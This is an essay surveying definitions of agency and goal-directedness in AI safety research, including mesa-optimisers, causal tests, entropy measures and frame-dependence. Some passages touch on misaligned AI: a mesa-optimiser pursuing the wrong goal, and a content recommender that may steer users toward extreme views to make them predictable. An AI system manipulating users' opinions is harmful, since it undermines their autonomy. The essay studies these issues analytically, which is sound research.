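In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. The chess program is a clear case because it compares moves using a scoring rule in its code. The thermostat stores a target temperature but doesn't search, since a single comparison determines whether the heater goes on. The stone, the ball and the bottle cap don't search either, although people may have searched for a good design for the cap.

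Filan takes a similar view. In a later review of his post, he describes agency as "a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

The definition matters for AI safety because training is a search, and it may produce a model that also searches, called a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger explained the resulting problems on the podcast AXRP (2021). Developers have to choose a training objective that matches what people want, which he calls outer alignment. If the trained model is a mesa-optimiser, they also have to make sure its own objective matches the training objective, which he calls inner alignment.

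| System | Improbable outcome | Returns to a target | Searches internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Depends on the baseline | Weakly | No |
| Ball in a bowl | Depends on the baseline | Yes | No |
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, with its room | No |
| Square-root program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, with its board and opponent | Yes |

The square-root program makes it harder to equate agency with search, because it searches for the number that scores best on an explicit objective but affects nothing beyond its own output.

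The definition may also exclude too much. No part of the human brain seems to store an explicit objective that the rest of the brain maximises. A small neural network meant to use keys to open chests may instead learn to head for the nearest key, and so have the wrong goal without doing any search. It can also be hard to tell whether a network is searching, because nobody wrote its computations as separate, labelled steps. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* notes that such boundaries are hard to draw in accounts based on internal mechanisms.

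### Responding to different consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A profit-maximising firm, for example, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

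The model has ordinary variables for the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines how it depends on the others. The mechanisms are the mouse's policy, the slipperiness p and the cheese's location probability q. An experimenter changes these mechanisms and lets the mouse learn about each change over repeated trials. The procedure then has three steps.

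1. Find out which mechanisms affect which others. The experimenter holds all but two of them fixed, varies one and checks whether the other responds. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse does better by choosing left, so its policy changes. If p falls to 0.25 instead, most moves go the wrong way, and the mouse again switches to left. The policy therefore depends on both.
2. Separate ends from means. The experimenter makes the chance of getting the cheese the same wherever the mouse ends up. The mouse then stops responding to the slipperiness, so its position mattered only as a means. To check that the mouse responds to q because of what its choice can achieve, the experimenter restores the cheese and makes the mouse's position independent of its choice. The mouse stops responding to q as well.
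3. Read off the agent. A variable whose mechanism responds to an end in this way is a decision, and the end is something the agent values. Here the mouse's choice is the decision, the cheese is the end, and the position is neither.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct description if the experimenter can change every mechanism freely, and if agents always act optimally and break ties in a fixed order. Otherwise, the procedure may find agents where there are none. It can also merge agents. For example, it treats a person and a robot assistant as one agent if they share the same goal.

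The paper uses the procedure to correct an earlier safety argument about systems that recommend online content. Such a system might push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, rather than for real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing people's opinions. But developers usually build these models from past users' behaviour. If recommendations had changed those users differently, the model would predict different clicks and the system would learn a different policy. So by the causal test, the system may still influence its users in a goal-directed way.

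By this test, the thermostat on its own isn't an agent. It responds to the weather, but if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. The test gives the same result for most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts when actions have different consequences, while the finished policy is usually fixed.

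By the same reasoning, the bottle cap and its designers form an agent, since the designers would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. Whether the chess program is an agent depends on how it is written. Suppose a tournament decided that the player who gets checkmated wins. A program with the usual goal in its code would keep trying to checkmate its opponent, while one that reads the rules from a file would change its play once someone updated the file.

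### How much a goal improves prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Someone can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them. MacDermott and colleagues also want a measure of how goal-directed a system is, instead of a yes-or-no answer.

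Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better an observer predicts a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing uniformly. The assumption has to allow for incompetence. For each level of success that is possible, the observer therefore takes the most random policy that achieves it. This policy favours better actions without assuming anything else about how the system chooses. The observer then uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best. In symbols,

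MEG = max E[Σ (log π\*(a | o) − log 1/n)],

where a is the action that the system takes after observing o, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. The sum runs over all its decisions, E is the average over the system's behaviour, and the maximum is over the policies π\* for the goal in question.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on the left or right equally often and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model is a mouse that wants cheese and gets it 80% of the time. This model's average log probability for the mouse's actions is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72 bits. A uniform guess gives −1 bit, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has an MEG of 1 bit, and one that chooses at random has an MEG of 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which changes the MEGs of 0.28 and 1 to 0.19 and 0.69.

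Doubling the value of cheese doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, because reliably avoiding it isn't an accident either.

The description lengths in *Agents and Devices* include the bits needed to state the goal and describe the planner, but MEG leaves them out. In the example of ten trips across a grid, the goal description took 158 bits and saved bits overall only after four trips. Under MEG, a single trip scores 40 bits if the goal is to arrive within 20 moves, because the goal predicts every move and a uniform guess takes 2 bits per move. Further trips make the estimate more reliable but don't raise the average. MEG also works for a single decision about an umbrella, which is too short to compress.

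MacDermott and colleagues rule out contrived goals by limiting what a goal may be about. For example, the observer might consider only goals about the mouse's position. If goals could be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy would get the highest possible score for the goal of acting exactly as it does.

The experiments used a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares, in which a simulated system has to reach a corner without going over a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for the actual reward and trained a small neural network to find the reward that best predicted the behaviour. In one experiment, they raised the share of random actions from 10% to 50%. MEG for the actual reward fell from 2.4 to 0.2, and MEG for the reward the network found fell from 26.1 to 2.9. Both were close to zero when 90% of actions were random.

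In the other experiment, the system always acted optimally, but the researchers made its task easier by enlarging the goal.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the actual reward | Best MEG found by the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues say larger goals score lower because more policies succeed at an easy task, which makes success weaker evidence of pursuing it. However, the score rises slightly from three squares to four, which doesn't fit this pattern. The network's scores stay high because the system always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicts its route better than the actual reward does. With one square, the network's score is lower than the actual reward's, probably because training stopped short of the best answer. The network's figures are only lower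 limits on the true maximum.

Larger problems may take too much computation, and the observer has to be able to run different policies in the system's environment. MEG also depends on what the observer treats as a decision. If the observer models the falling stone as choosing among six directions, and considers goals about its height, the stone gets the highest possible score for the goal of being lower. It would fail the test of Kenton and colleagues, because it would fall the same way whatever the consequences.

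A machine that plays back recorded moves raises a similar problem. It scores as highly as the system that planned the moves, as long as the environment doesn't change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG after deliberately changing the environment, such as by moving a wall, might fix this, but they leave it for future work.

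## Does perfect optimisation make an agent predictable?

Kapelko's paradox sets the two families of definitions against each other in three steps:

1. An ideal optimiser always acts rationally, and therefore predictably.
2. If its behaviour is predictable, it is computable and loses complexity.
3. An ideal agent therefore loses its freedom, by the first family's standard.

The first family also requires an agent's behaviour to be incompressible, so by its definition the best possible optimiser isn't an agent at all.

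Kapelko takes his idea of the ideal optimiser from Watson, but the delayed gratification in Watson's account is often hard to predict. A beginner watching a grandmaster give up a queen probably expected a different move.

The step from predictability to lost complexity has a different problem: it does not depend on optimisation. Any deterministic program's actions, given its observations, contain no more information than its policy. A chess program that always picks the worst legal move therefore has no more complexity than one that plays perfectly.

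"Predictable" is also vague in this argument. An observer may be able to predict where a system will end up but not what it will do on the way. A system may also be predictable to one observer but not to another who has less time or information.

### Predicting the result without the steps

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend, a local, drives him to the airport. At each junction, the visitor can't tell whether his friend will turn left, turn right or go straight. Yet he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if they had started elsewhere in the city. He only has to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the roads. A trip with 20 junctions and three ways onward at each has about 3.5 billion possible sequences of turns, and he can rule out nearly all the ones that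 end somewhere else.

Chess is a similar case. Suppose Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any given position he would make the same guess about either player's move. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of who will win.

Goal-based definitions require predictable outcomes, whereas the incompressibility requirement concerns the actions. A system can satisfy both, as Ashby's regulator did when it kept a dial at 0 with responses that looked random. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the same point about a thermostat set to 20 °C. He could predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heater would switch on, because that depended on the weather and the number of people in the room.

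A predictable result isn't enough for agency, however. Another commenter pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Several people replied that this prediction works differently from predicting that Kasparov will win. The probabilities of each bounce are enough to show that the ball will reach the bottom, without assuming that it is trying to go anywhere. A weak player's probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves don't imply that Kasparov will win, so the prediction has to come from knowing that he is trying to win. The ball also never climbs in order to fall further later, and if someone blocks the hole, it comes to rest somewhere else.

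### Vingean agency

An observer sees Vingean agency when they can predict that a system will succeed but not what it will do. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski named it in 2022 after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Vinge's remark that writers face a problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own.

In Demski's example, an observer, Bob, believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't work out what she will do, so her goals are his only guide to what will happen. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains why this ignorance is unavoidable when the other party is more capable. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue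 by making the predicted moves. A system that is worse than people overall may still surprise them, though, if it searches among options that they tend to overlook.

Vingean agency requires Bob to attribute goals to Alice, but hardly any beliefs separate from his own. If she wants cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude there is probably cheese on the left. He doesn't have to record this as Alice's opinion, because he has no reason to think she is mistaken. In Dennett's intentional stance, by contrast, the observer predicts people's behaviour from their goals and beliefs, including beliefs the observer knows to be false.

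Demski noted that this kind of agency disappears if Bob learns more than Alice or can calculate faster, because he can then predict each of her actions directly without mentioning her goals. *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* accepts the consequence that humans would have no agency from a superintelligence's point of view. This is a strange result, since Alice could stop being an agent without changing in any way.

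A commenter on Demski's post replied that every useful abstraction becomes unnecessary for an observer who can compute everything. Most people would predict that a helium balloon will rise because it is less dense than air. Someone who could track every molecule would get the same answer by adding up the forces on the balloon, but that doesn't make density an illusion. Demski answered that his concern was instead that theories of rational choice usually describe agents from the viewpoint of someone who already knows all their decisions. He compared this to trying to understand entropy without any uncertainty, and suspected that it is one reason these theories connect poorly with accounts of optimisation.

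The balloon example defends goals better than it defends Vingean agency. The balloon is still less dense than air when somebody tracks its molecules. Likewise, even when the visitor knows every turn in advance, his friend would still take another route if a bridge were closed. But if the definition requires the observer to be ignorant of the turns, it no longer applies to the friend once the visitor knows them.

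In 2023, Demski proposed a more exact test that doesn't explicitly require ignorance. Bob regards Alice as an agent that pursues U if, with U as his own goal, he would copy whatever choice he learned she had made. The visitor's friend passes, because a stranger who wanted to reach the airport would copy a local driver's turns. A commenter objected that a strong chess player wouldn't copy a weak one, and so wouldn't recognise the weak player as an agent. Demski replied that the strong player can adopt a more limited point of view, with less time or information. He had earlier given the example of ants in his house. He knows roughly how they find food there, but it usually takes less effort to assume that they will.

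### When the best policy is to flip a coin

In some games, even a perfect optimiser has to be unpredictable. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. One player wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny to them if they don't.

A player whose choices follow a pattern loses every round to an opponent who has worked it out. A player who flips a fair coin each round breaks even on average against any opponent, and no other policy guarantees as much. If both players flip coins, neither can do better by changing policy alone, so the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium. According to *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015), the only equilibrium over n rounds is for both players to choose at random, independently and with equal probabilities, in every round. This policy can be stated in a few bits, but the record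 of a player's choices grows by about one incompressible bit per round.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, showed that if a player has only n(1 − γ) random bits for n rounds, an opponent who knows the player's program can win at least γ pennies per round on average. If the player has 60 random bits for 100 rounds, for example, the opponent can win at least 40 pennies on average.

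The opponent lists all 2⁶⁰ possible sequences of the player's coin flips and works out the moves each would produce. After every round, the opponent crosses out the sequences that don't fit what the player did, and in the next round bets on the move that most of the remaining sequences would produce.

Spreading the randomness over more rounds, with less than a full bit in each, doesn't help the player. If the next move is heads in three quarters of the remaining possibilities, it still uses up 0.81 bits, but the opponent wins half a penny on average. The player could use less randomness for the same average loss by using a full bit in some rounds and none in the others.

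However, 2⁶⁰ is about a billion billion, and few opponents could check so many possibilities. Budinich and Fortnow therefore also consider players whose computing time can grow only polynomially with the number of rounds. Such players can come very close to equilibrium with far fewer than n random bits if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and cryptographers generally assume that they exist. If they do, a player can replace the coin with a pseudorandom generator and a short random seed. The moves are then highly compressible, yet no efficient opponent can predict them noticeably better than by guessing. This player is unpredictable in practice despite having very little complexity, whereas Kapelko's second step treats complexity and unpredictability as going together.

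Removing the limit on computing time gives the opposite result. Hu (2008), in *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, studies endlessly repeated games of this kind between players who can compute everything that a Turing machine can, and possibly more. An equilibrium exists only if neither player can compute the other's strategy, so no deterministic program could play it without outside help. This is the closest that any result comes to deriving the first family's requirement from optimisation. But the behaviour doesn't have to look fully random. Hu shows that one equilibrium strategy for matching pennies never has more tails than heads at any point in the record, a regularity that a statistical test for randomness would detect. The opponent can't profit from it, because no computable rule can pick out rounds in which heads is more common in the long run.

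Matching pennies refutes the general claim that ideal optimisers are predictable, but it is a special case because the opponent gains by predicting the player. Against an opponent who always plays heads, the best policy is to play the same side every time. Chess players see each other's moves before they reply, so perfect play requires no randomness. An optimiser with a poor memory, like the absent-minded driver, may need to randomise even without such an opponent, but in many tasks a deterministic policy does as well as any other.

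### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Rational players may be unable to predict each other even if neither chooses at random. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) change the prizes in matching pennies. For example, if both players choose heads, player B buys player A an ice cream, and if both choose tails, B buys A a milkshake. If the coins don't match, A buys B a cola or a bag of crisps. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

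Suppose that after ten rounds B seems to be alternating between heads and tails, with tails due next. A wants to match B, so A decides to play tails. But if B is good at predicting A, she will foresee this and play heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Whenever one player settles on a move based on a prediction, an opponent who predicts equally well will foresee that move and make the prediction wrong.

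The players could avoid this only if at least one of them intended to choose at random. A rational player chooses at random only when both options are exactly equally attractive. For example, if B thinks that A will play heads with a probability of 0.127, B's tastes for the four outcomes must make her two options equally attractive at exactly that probability. Foster and Young assume that the players' tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range before the game starts, so the probability of this is zero. In almost every round, at least one player therefore makes a bad prediction. This argument covers players who care only about the current round, but Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead, whatever beliefs they start with and however they learn.

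An outsider can still find regularities in such games. If each player assumes that the opponent's past frequencies will continue and chooses the best response, the long-run frequencies of their moves approach the equilibrium. Each player also nearly always makes a definite choice, so an outsider who knew both players' tastes, beliefs and methods could calculate every move, even though the players cannot predict each other's moves.

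Telling a system about a prediction can also change what it does. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* discusses a device that acts against any prediction revealed to it. Lloyd's proof that no predictor is always fast enough used a similar contrary decider. For example, a lamp could receive a message predicting whether it will be on or off, and then do the opposite. An engineer can easily predict what the lamp will do if she keeps the prediction from it, but she will always be wrong if she has to send it the prediction. The lamp is deterministic and can be described in a line or two, and few people would call it free just because it makes the predictions it receives wrong.

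### Kapelko's appeal to past experience

Kapelko resolves the paradox differently, by claiming that predicting an agent requires its entire past experience. In his view, an agent is a continuous representation of everything it has experienced, not just its "source code" (its DNA or neural network).

Perfect optimisation makes an agent only partly predictable. Two copies of a route planner may choose different roads from the same house to the same airport because only one has learned that a bridge is closed. An observer who knows only their shared goal and program can't predict which road each will choose.

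However, the difference between them comes from what they observed. The same is true of any device with a memory, even one that only displays last month's temperatures.

An observer often doesn't need the whole past either. A program's next action depends on its current memory and its latest input, so a copy of the memory is enough. For example, people can run a trained neural network without its training data, because the weights contain everything the network retained. Kapelko says that an agent's history can't be broken down into separate states, because otherwise its actions would be predictable from any one of them. This is a reason to want the history to be indivisible, but it doesn't show that it is. Any agent that runs on a computer has such states, and the paradox returns for an observer who can copy one, because that observer can predict the agent for as long as its inputs are known.

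### Curiosity and empowerment

Kapelko then defines an agent as a continuous representation that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment. He intends curiosity to supply the novelty that the first family requires, and empowerment to supply the control that the second requires.

His formula for curiosity is

L_Curiosity = −Σ p(x) log q(x),

where p(x) is the actual probability of an event x and q(x) is the probability that the agent's model gives it. If something happens that the model gave a probability of one eighth, the formula gives 3 bits. Kapelko calls it the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures only how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. In fact it is the cross-entropy, which also includes the entropy of the event itself. For an agent that correctly believes a coin to be fair, the divergence is zero, but the printed formula gives 1 bit per flip.

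Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much control a system could have over its future. It is

𝔈 = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ) = max [H(Sₜ₊ₙ) − H(Sₜ₊ₙ | Aⁿ)],

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and Sₜ₊ₙ is what the system's sensors register afterwards. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. Empowerment is high if the available actions lead to many different results and each result follows reliably from the actions. A robot that can move to any of four neighbouring squares has an empowerment of 2 bits for one step. In a dead end, three of its four moves leave it where it is, so its empowerment is 1 bit. In a locked cell one square wide, it is zero.

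Because empowerment is a maximum, it depends on a system's options and not on how the system uses them. Over three moves, the coin-flipping device can reach four different positions, so its empowerment is 2 bits. A planner that could make the same moves in the same place would have the same empowerment.

Kapelko combines the two quantities in the function

A = α·L_Curiosity + β·L_Empowerment + γ·L_Mesa,

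where L_Empowerment is 𝔈, L_Mesa stands for the goals of any mesa-optimisers, and α, β and γ are weights. He says that agency arises in a system that minimises A. But the function adds empowerment, so if the weights are positive, minimising it makes the system less able to control anything. Leaving the mesa-optimisers aside, a system in a locked cell with blank walls reaches the lowest possible value, because it has nothing to mispredict and no influence on what it will see.

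Subtracting empowerment would correct this, but the curiosity term has a similar problem. Kapelko describes curiosity as a reward for prediction errors, which sends the agent to places its model predicts badly so that it can learn. Minimising the errors could instead keep it in front of a blank wall. An agent could seek errors when it decides where to go and minimise them when it updates its model, but the printed function doesn't separate the two.

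Changing the sign of empowerment also affects Kapelko's claim that the function is convex, which roughly means that it has a single valley, so going downhill always leads to the bottom. From this he argues that agency is likely to emerge by itself when developers train large models. He argues that the function is smooth but gives no separate argument that it is convex. The mouse on the icy floor shows the difficulty. If it always moves in the direction it chooses, it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it always slips the opposite way, it also has 1 bit, since it can choose left to go right. If it goes either way at random, it has none. Once the function subtracts empowerment, it has two equally good valleys with a hill between them.

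Kapelko measures how much of an agent a system is by comparing its objective with the ideal function A. He converts both into rewards, removes differences that don't affect which behaviour is best, such as differences of scale, and calculates the distance between the results. Any problem with A is therefore also a problem with the measurement.

As informal evidence for his definition, Kapelko considers six goals that would help with almost any other goal, including self-preservation and acquiring resources, and finds that curiosity or empowerment covers each of them. Many final goals don't fit so well. A chess program that delivers checkmate ends the game and leaves itself no further moves, so a program that maximised only empowerment would put off winning. Kapelko says that his definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds" and may not be the only one.

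### Where the two families still disagree

The paradox fails as a proof, but the two families of definitions still give opposite answers for some systems. The coin-flipping device scores highest under the incompressibility requirement, but it is not an agent under goal-based definitions because it doesn't steer towards anything. Yudkowsky, quoted by Yampolskiy, distinguishes the creative unpredictability of intelligence from the noise of a random number generator.

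The coin-flipping device is also a problem for the second family, because a perfect player of matching pennies can produce exactly the same record. The goal-directedness measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives that player a score of zero, since no goal predicts its moves better than a uniform guess does. Changing the prizes would reveal the difference. If matching on heads paid two pennies and everything else stayed the same, the opponent would choose heads less often, and the best policy for the player who wants to match would be to choose heads only 40% of the time. A perfect player would make this change, whereas the device would still choose heads half of the time. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues tests for this kind of response, so it can recognise an optimiser that record-based measures miss.

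The families also disagree about an optimiser that somebody fully understands, such as a deterministic chess program whose programmer has a copy and enough time to run it. She can predict every move it makes, so it fails the first family's requirement. It still meets the goal-based definitions, because it reaches checkmate even when the opponent tries something new.

Intuition doesn't clearly favour the first family here. A commenter on *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* thought the video game players discussed in the post had seemed robotic because they were predictably wrong. The commenter doubted that an expert who could foresee a player's moves by following the player's reasoning and agreeing with it would call that player a robot. A perfect optimiser would be predictable in this way to anyone able to follow its reasoning. Another commenter suggested that AlphaGo seems intelligent even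 to the people who wrote it, at least while they are playing against it.

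## Does the answer depend on the observer, and can it be computed?

Under Demski's first account, the friend who drives to the airport stops being an agent once his passenger knows every turn in advance. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a 2025 paper by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, argues that all judgements of agency depend on the observer in some way, because nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a reference frame. A frame is a set of commitments about what counts as the system, its actions, its goals and its adaptations. Even when observers agree on a frame, there may be no program that can apply their definition to every system.

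### Four properties and the choices behind them

Abel and colleagues start from a 2009 account of agency by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others. Under this account, a system with agency has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that, for each property, an observer has to choose something before deciding whether the system has it.

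The observer's most obvious choice is where to draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or as an object in the hand, depending on the activity. A thermostat might be just a sensor and a switch, or might include the heater. A learning program that processes its observations with a neural network might include the whole network and a random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. Where the boundary is drawn can even change the program's best policy.

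The source of an action depends on which causal variables the observer considers. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, whereas a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall. Kenton and colleagues' causal test can make such judgements precise, but they acknowledge that their results are relative to the variables in the model.

Goals are harder still, because an observer can attribute one to anything with outputs. Abel and colleagues point out that even a broken thermostat that always outputs "20°" could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

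Finally, the observer has to choose which changes count as adaptation. A thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule never changes, so it is adaptive only if a change in output is enough.

Since agency requires all four properties, Abel and colleagues conclude that it also depends on the frame. They call their argument purely philosophical and leave a proof and an exact definition of frames to future work.

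The argument shows that observers must make choices, but it gives less support to the claim that these choices are arbitrary. Choosing a boundary can mean choosing a question. "Is the thermostat an agent?" and "Are the thermostat and heater together an agent?" are about different objects, so different answers don't conflict. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three properties also depend on the frame. However, "adaptivity" may be one word for two properties, and everyone can agree that the thermostat changes its output but not its rule. The argument about goals is stronger, because two observers may agree on everything a system does and would do, and still attribute different goals to it.

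### What a frame settles

Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second through a train travelling at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. But there is only one correct answer in each frame. Similarly, observers who agree on the variables in the mouse-and-cheese experiment can check each other's conclusion that the mouse is an agent.

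But physics also has a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, so someone beside the track can work out what the passenger would measure. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency. Without one, it can be hard to tell whether two observers really disagree or are describing the same facts in different frames.

Some frames also predict better than others. Suppose a thermostat's heater is stuck on and half of the next 100 temperature readings are above 20 °C. An observer who assumes the thermostat is keeping the room at 20 °C will wrongly expect the heater to be off 50 times, while one who assumes the heater is stuck on will be right every time. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames by their predictive or explanatory power, though they think it is unclear which such principles are defensible.

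Predictive power can't settle every dispute, because observers may want to predict different things. Knowing the thermostat's goal is enough to predict next week's room temperature, but someone who wants to know when its switch will wear out needs a mechanical description.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) divides agency into four levels and notes that researchers may also disagree about which level is enough to qualify as agency. People debating morality and free will usually assume the highest level, while those who use the intentional stance start from the lowest. The paper favours an alternative called agent determinism, which is meant to explain how a system initiates its actions.

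### Where the observer's choices enter

Each of the main definitions and measures requires at least one choice by the observer.

| Definition or measure | What the observer chooses | Example of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Incompressible behaviour | Programming language | Every length can change, but only up to a constant |
| Unpredictable behaviour | The predictor's information and computing time | A pseudorandom generator looks random only to a predictor with limited time |
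| Behaviour that is shorter to describe by its goal | Prior probabilities of goals and devices | A path from one balloon to another suggests an agent only if agents may switch goals |
| Optimisation power | Baseline | A stone on the ground scores 10 bits or none |
| Causal test | Variables in the model | The procedure finds no agent if the model leaves out the mouse's policy |
| Goal-directedness (MEG) | What counts as a decision, and which goals to consider | A falling stone gets the highest score if its direction counts as a decision |
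| Autonomy as the system's influence on its own next state | What counts as the system's state | The coin-flipping device scores 0 or about 3.4 bits |

Some of these choices make agency more subjective than others. Computing time is a property of the predictor that other people can check, for example by testing whether a particular computer can predict a particular generator within an hour.

Changing the baseline for optimisation power changes the scores but can't reverse their order. Suppose two observers agree that a room is better the closer it is to 20 °C. Thermostat A leaves its room half a degree away and thermostat B leaves its room two degrees away. If an unheated room would get at least as close as A on one evening in 32 and at least as close as B on one evening in 8, A scores 5 bits and B scores 3. In a milder climate, the chances might be one in 8 and one in 2, so A would score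 3 bits and B would score 1. A never scores less than B, because any temperature within half a degree of the target is also within two degrees of it.

The choice of programming language sometimes stops mattering as evidence accumulates. In the grid example, the goal description becomes shorter than the list of moves after enough trips, however long the planner is in the observer's language.

This doesn't work if the devices include every possible program, since one of them is an interpreter that can run any agent. Orseau and colleagues calculate that, without a penalty for running time, the evidence for an agent can never exceed the interpreter's length in bits. That length depends on the programming language, and a longer record doesn't raise the limit.

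### Treating a system as if it had a goal

Simon McGregor, Nathaniel Virgo and Martin Biehl accept that the observer has choices and study which interpretations are possible. Their "as-if" approach asks what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and takes no position on whether a true agent needs something more. Sceptics may be right that thermostats lack an important property, but McGregor and colleagues think it is still worth explaining how a thermostat behaves like an agent.

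A thermostat also shows why several interpretations can fit the same behaviour. One observer might say that it wants the room to be at 20 °C and believes that the heater warms the room. Another might say that it wants the room to be as far from 20 °C as possible and believes that the heater cools it. Both observers would expect the heater to come on when the room is cold and go off when it is warm. The second interpretation attributes a false belief to the thermostat, but it explains the behaviour equally well.

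*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* defines precisely when a machine's internal states represent beliefs consistently. The observer assigns each state a belief, expressed as probabilities for some hidden situation. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the new state's belief must be the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

In the paper's example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that a hidden variable has a certain value. The machine changes its action when this number passes about 0.12. The hidden variable and rewards need not exist outside the interpretation. The actual environment is irrelevant because the beliefs only have to be consistent, not correct. If the observer attributes only beliefs to the machine, and not goals, even a machine without outputs can be consistently interpreted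 as influencing the hidden variable.

This is more permissive than most work on the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that also attributes beliefs to physical systems. According to McGregor and colleagues, its researchers tend to look for one privileged set of beliefs, related to the environment the system is actually in.

One of their theorems shows how far apart the permissible interpretations can be. Suppose a deaf robot has to ring a bell at least once. It presses a button, which rings the bell with a probability of 0.9. Lever A will then ring the bell only if the button rang it, while lever B will ring it if the button failed. The robot should pull lever B, because a second ring is worth nothing.

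One observer can explain this choice by saying that the robot is certain the bell has not rung. Another can say that the robot thinks the bell has probably rung, but pulls lever B because it realises that its next action matters only if the bell hasn't rung. The robot does the same thing under both interpretations.

McGregor and colleagues prove a general version of this result for systems without limits on memory or computation. If a policy is the best one for some problem, it remains the best after any possible sequence of inputs and actions, provided that the observer updates the system's supposed beliefs by "value-laden filtering". This method follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that success has not yet occurred, even if it has. They also prove that there is always another interpretation that uses only the inputs and actions, so behaviour alone can't show whether the robot believes it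 has failed.

They show that a contrived goal can make any deterministic policy the only best one, and they also prove the converse. No goal can do this for a random policy, because a random policy is a mixture of other policies, and at least one of those must do at least as well. So a goal can fully determine a system's behaviour if and only if the system is deterministic. They suspect that limits on memory and computation may help explain why some interpretations are more natural than others.

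### Why no program can recognise every agent

Once observers have agreed on a frame, they might want a program that can determine whether any other program is an agent. No such program exists if the definition of an agent depends only on how programs respond to their inputs. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s, which covers every property of this kind that some programs have and others lack.

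The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a tester could recognise every agent, and a program that never acts is not an agent. For any program p and any input, we can write a new program that runs p on that input, ignores the result, and then plays chess as the chess program does. If p stops, the new program plays chess and is an agent. Otherwise, it never makes a move and is not an agent. The tester could therefore determine whether any given program stops on a given input, which is impossible. If the definition counts a program that never acts as an agent, the same argument works with a non-agent in place of the chess program.

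Rice's theorem doesn't directly apply to definitions based on how a program works inside, such as Hubinger's requirement of internal search. Two programs might play the same moves even though one searches for them and the other reads them from a table. But a similar problem arises, because a program may contain a search routine it never uses, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever reach a particular routine.

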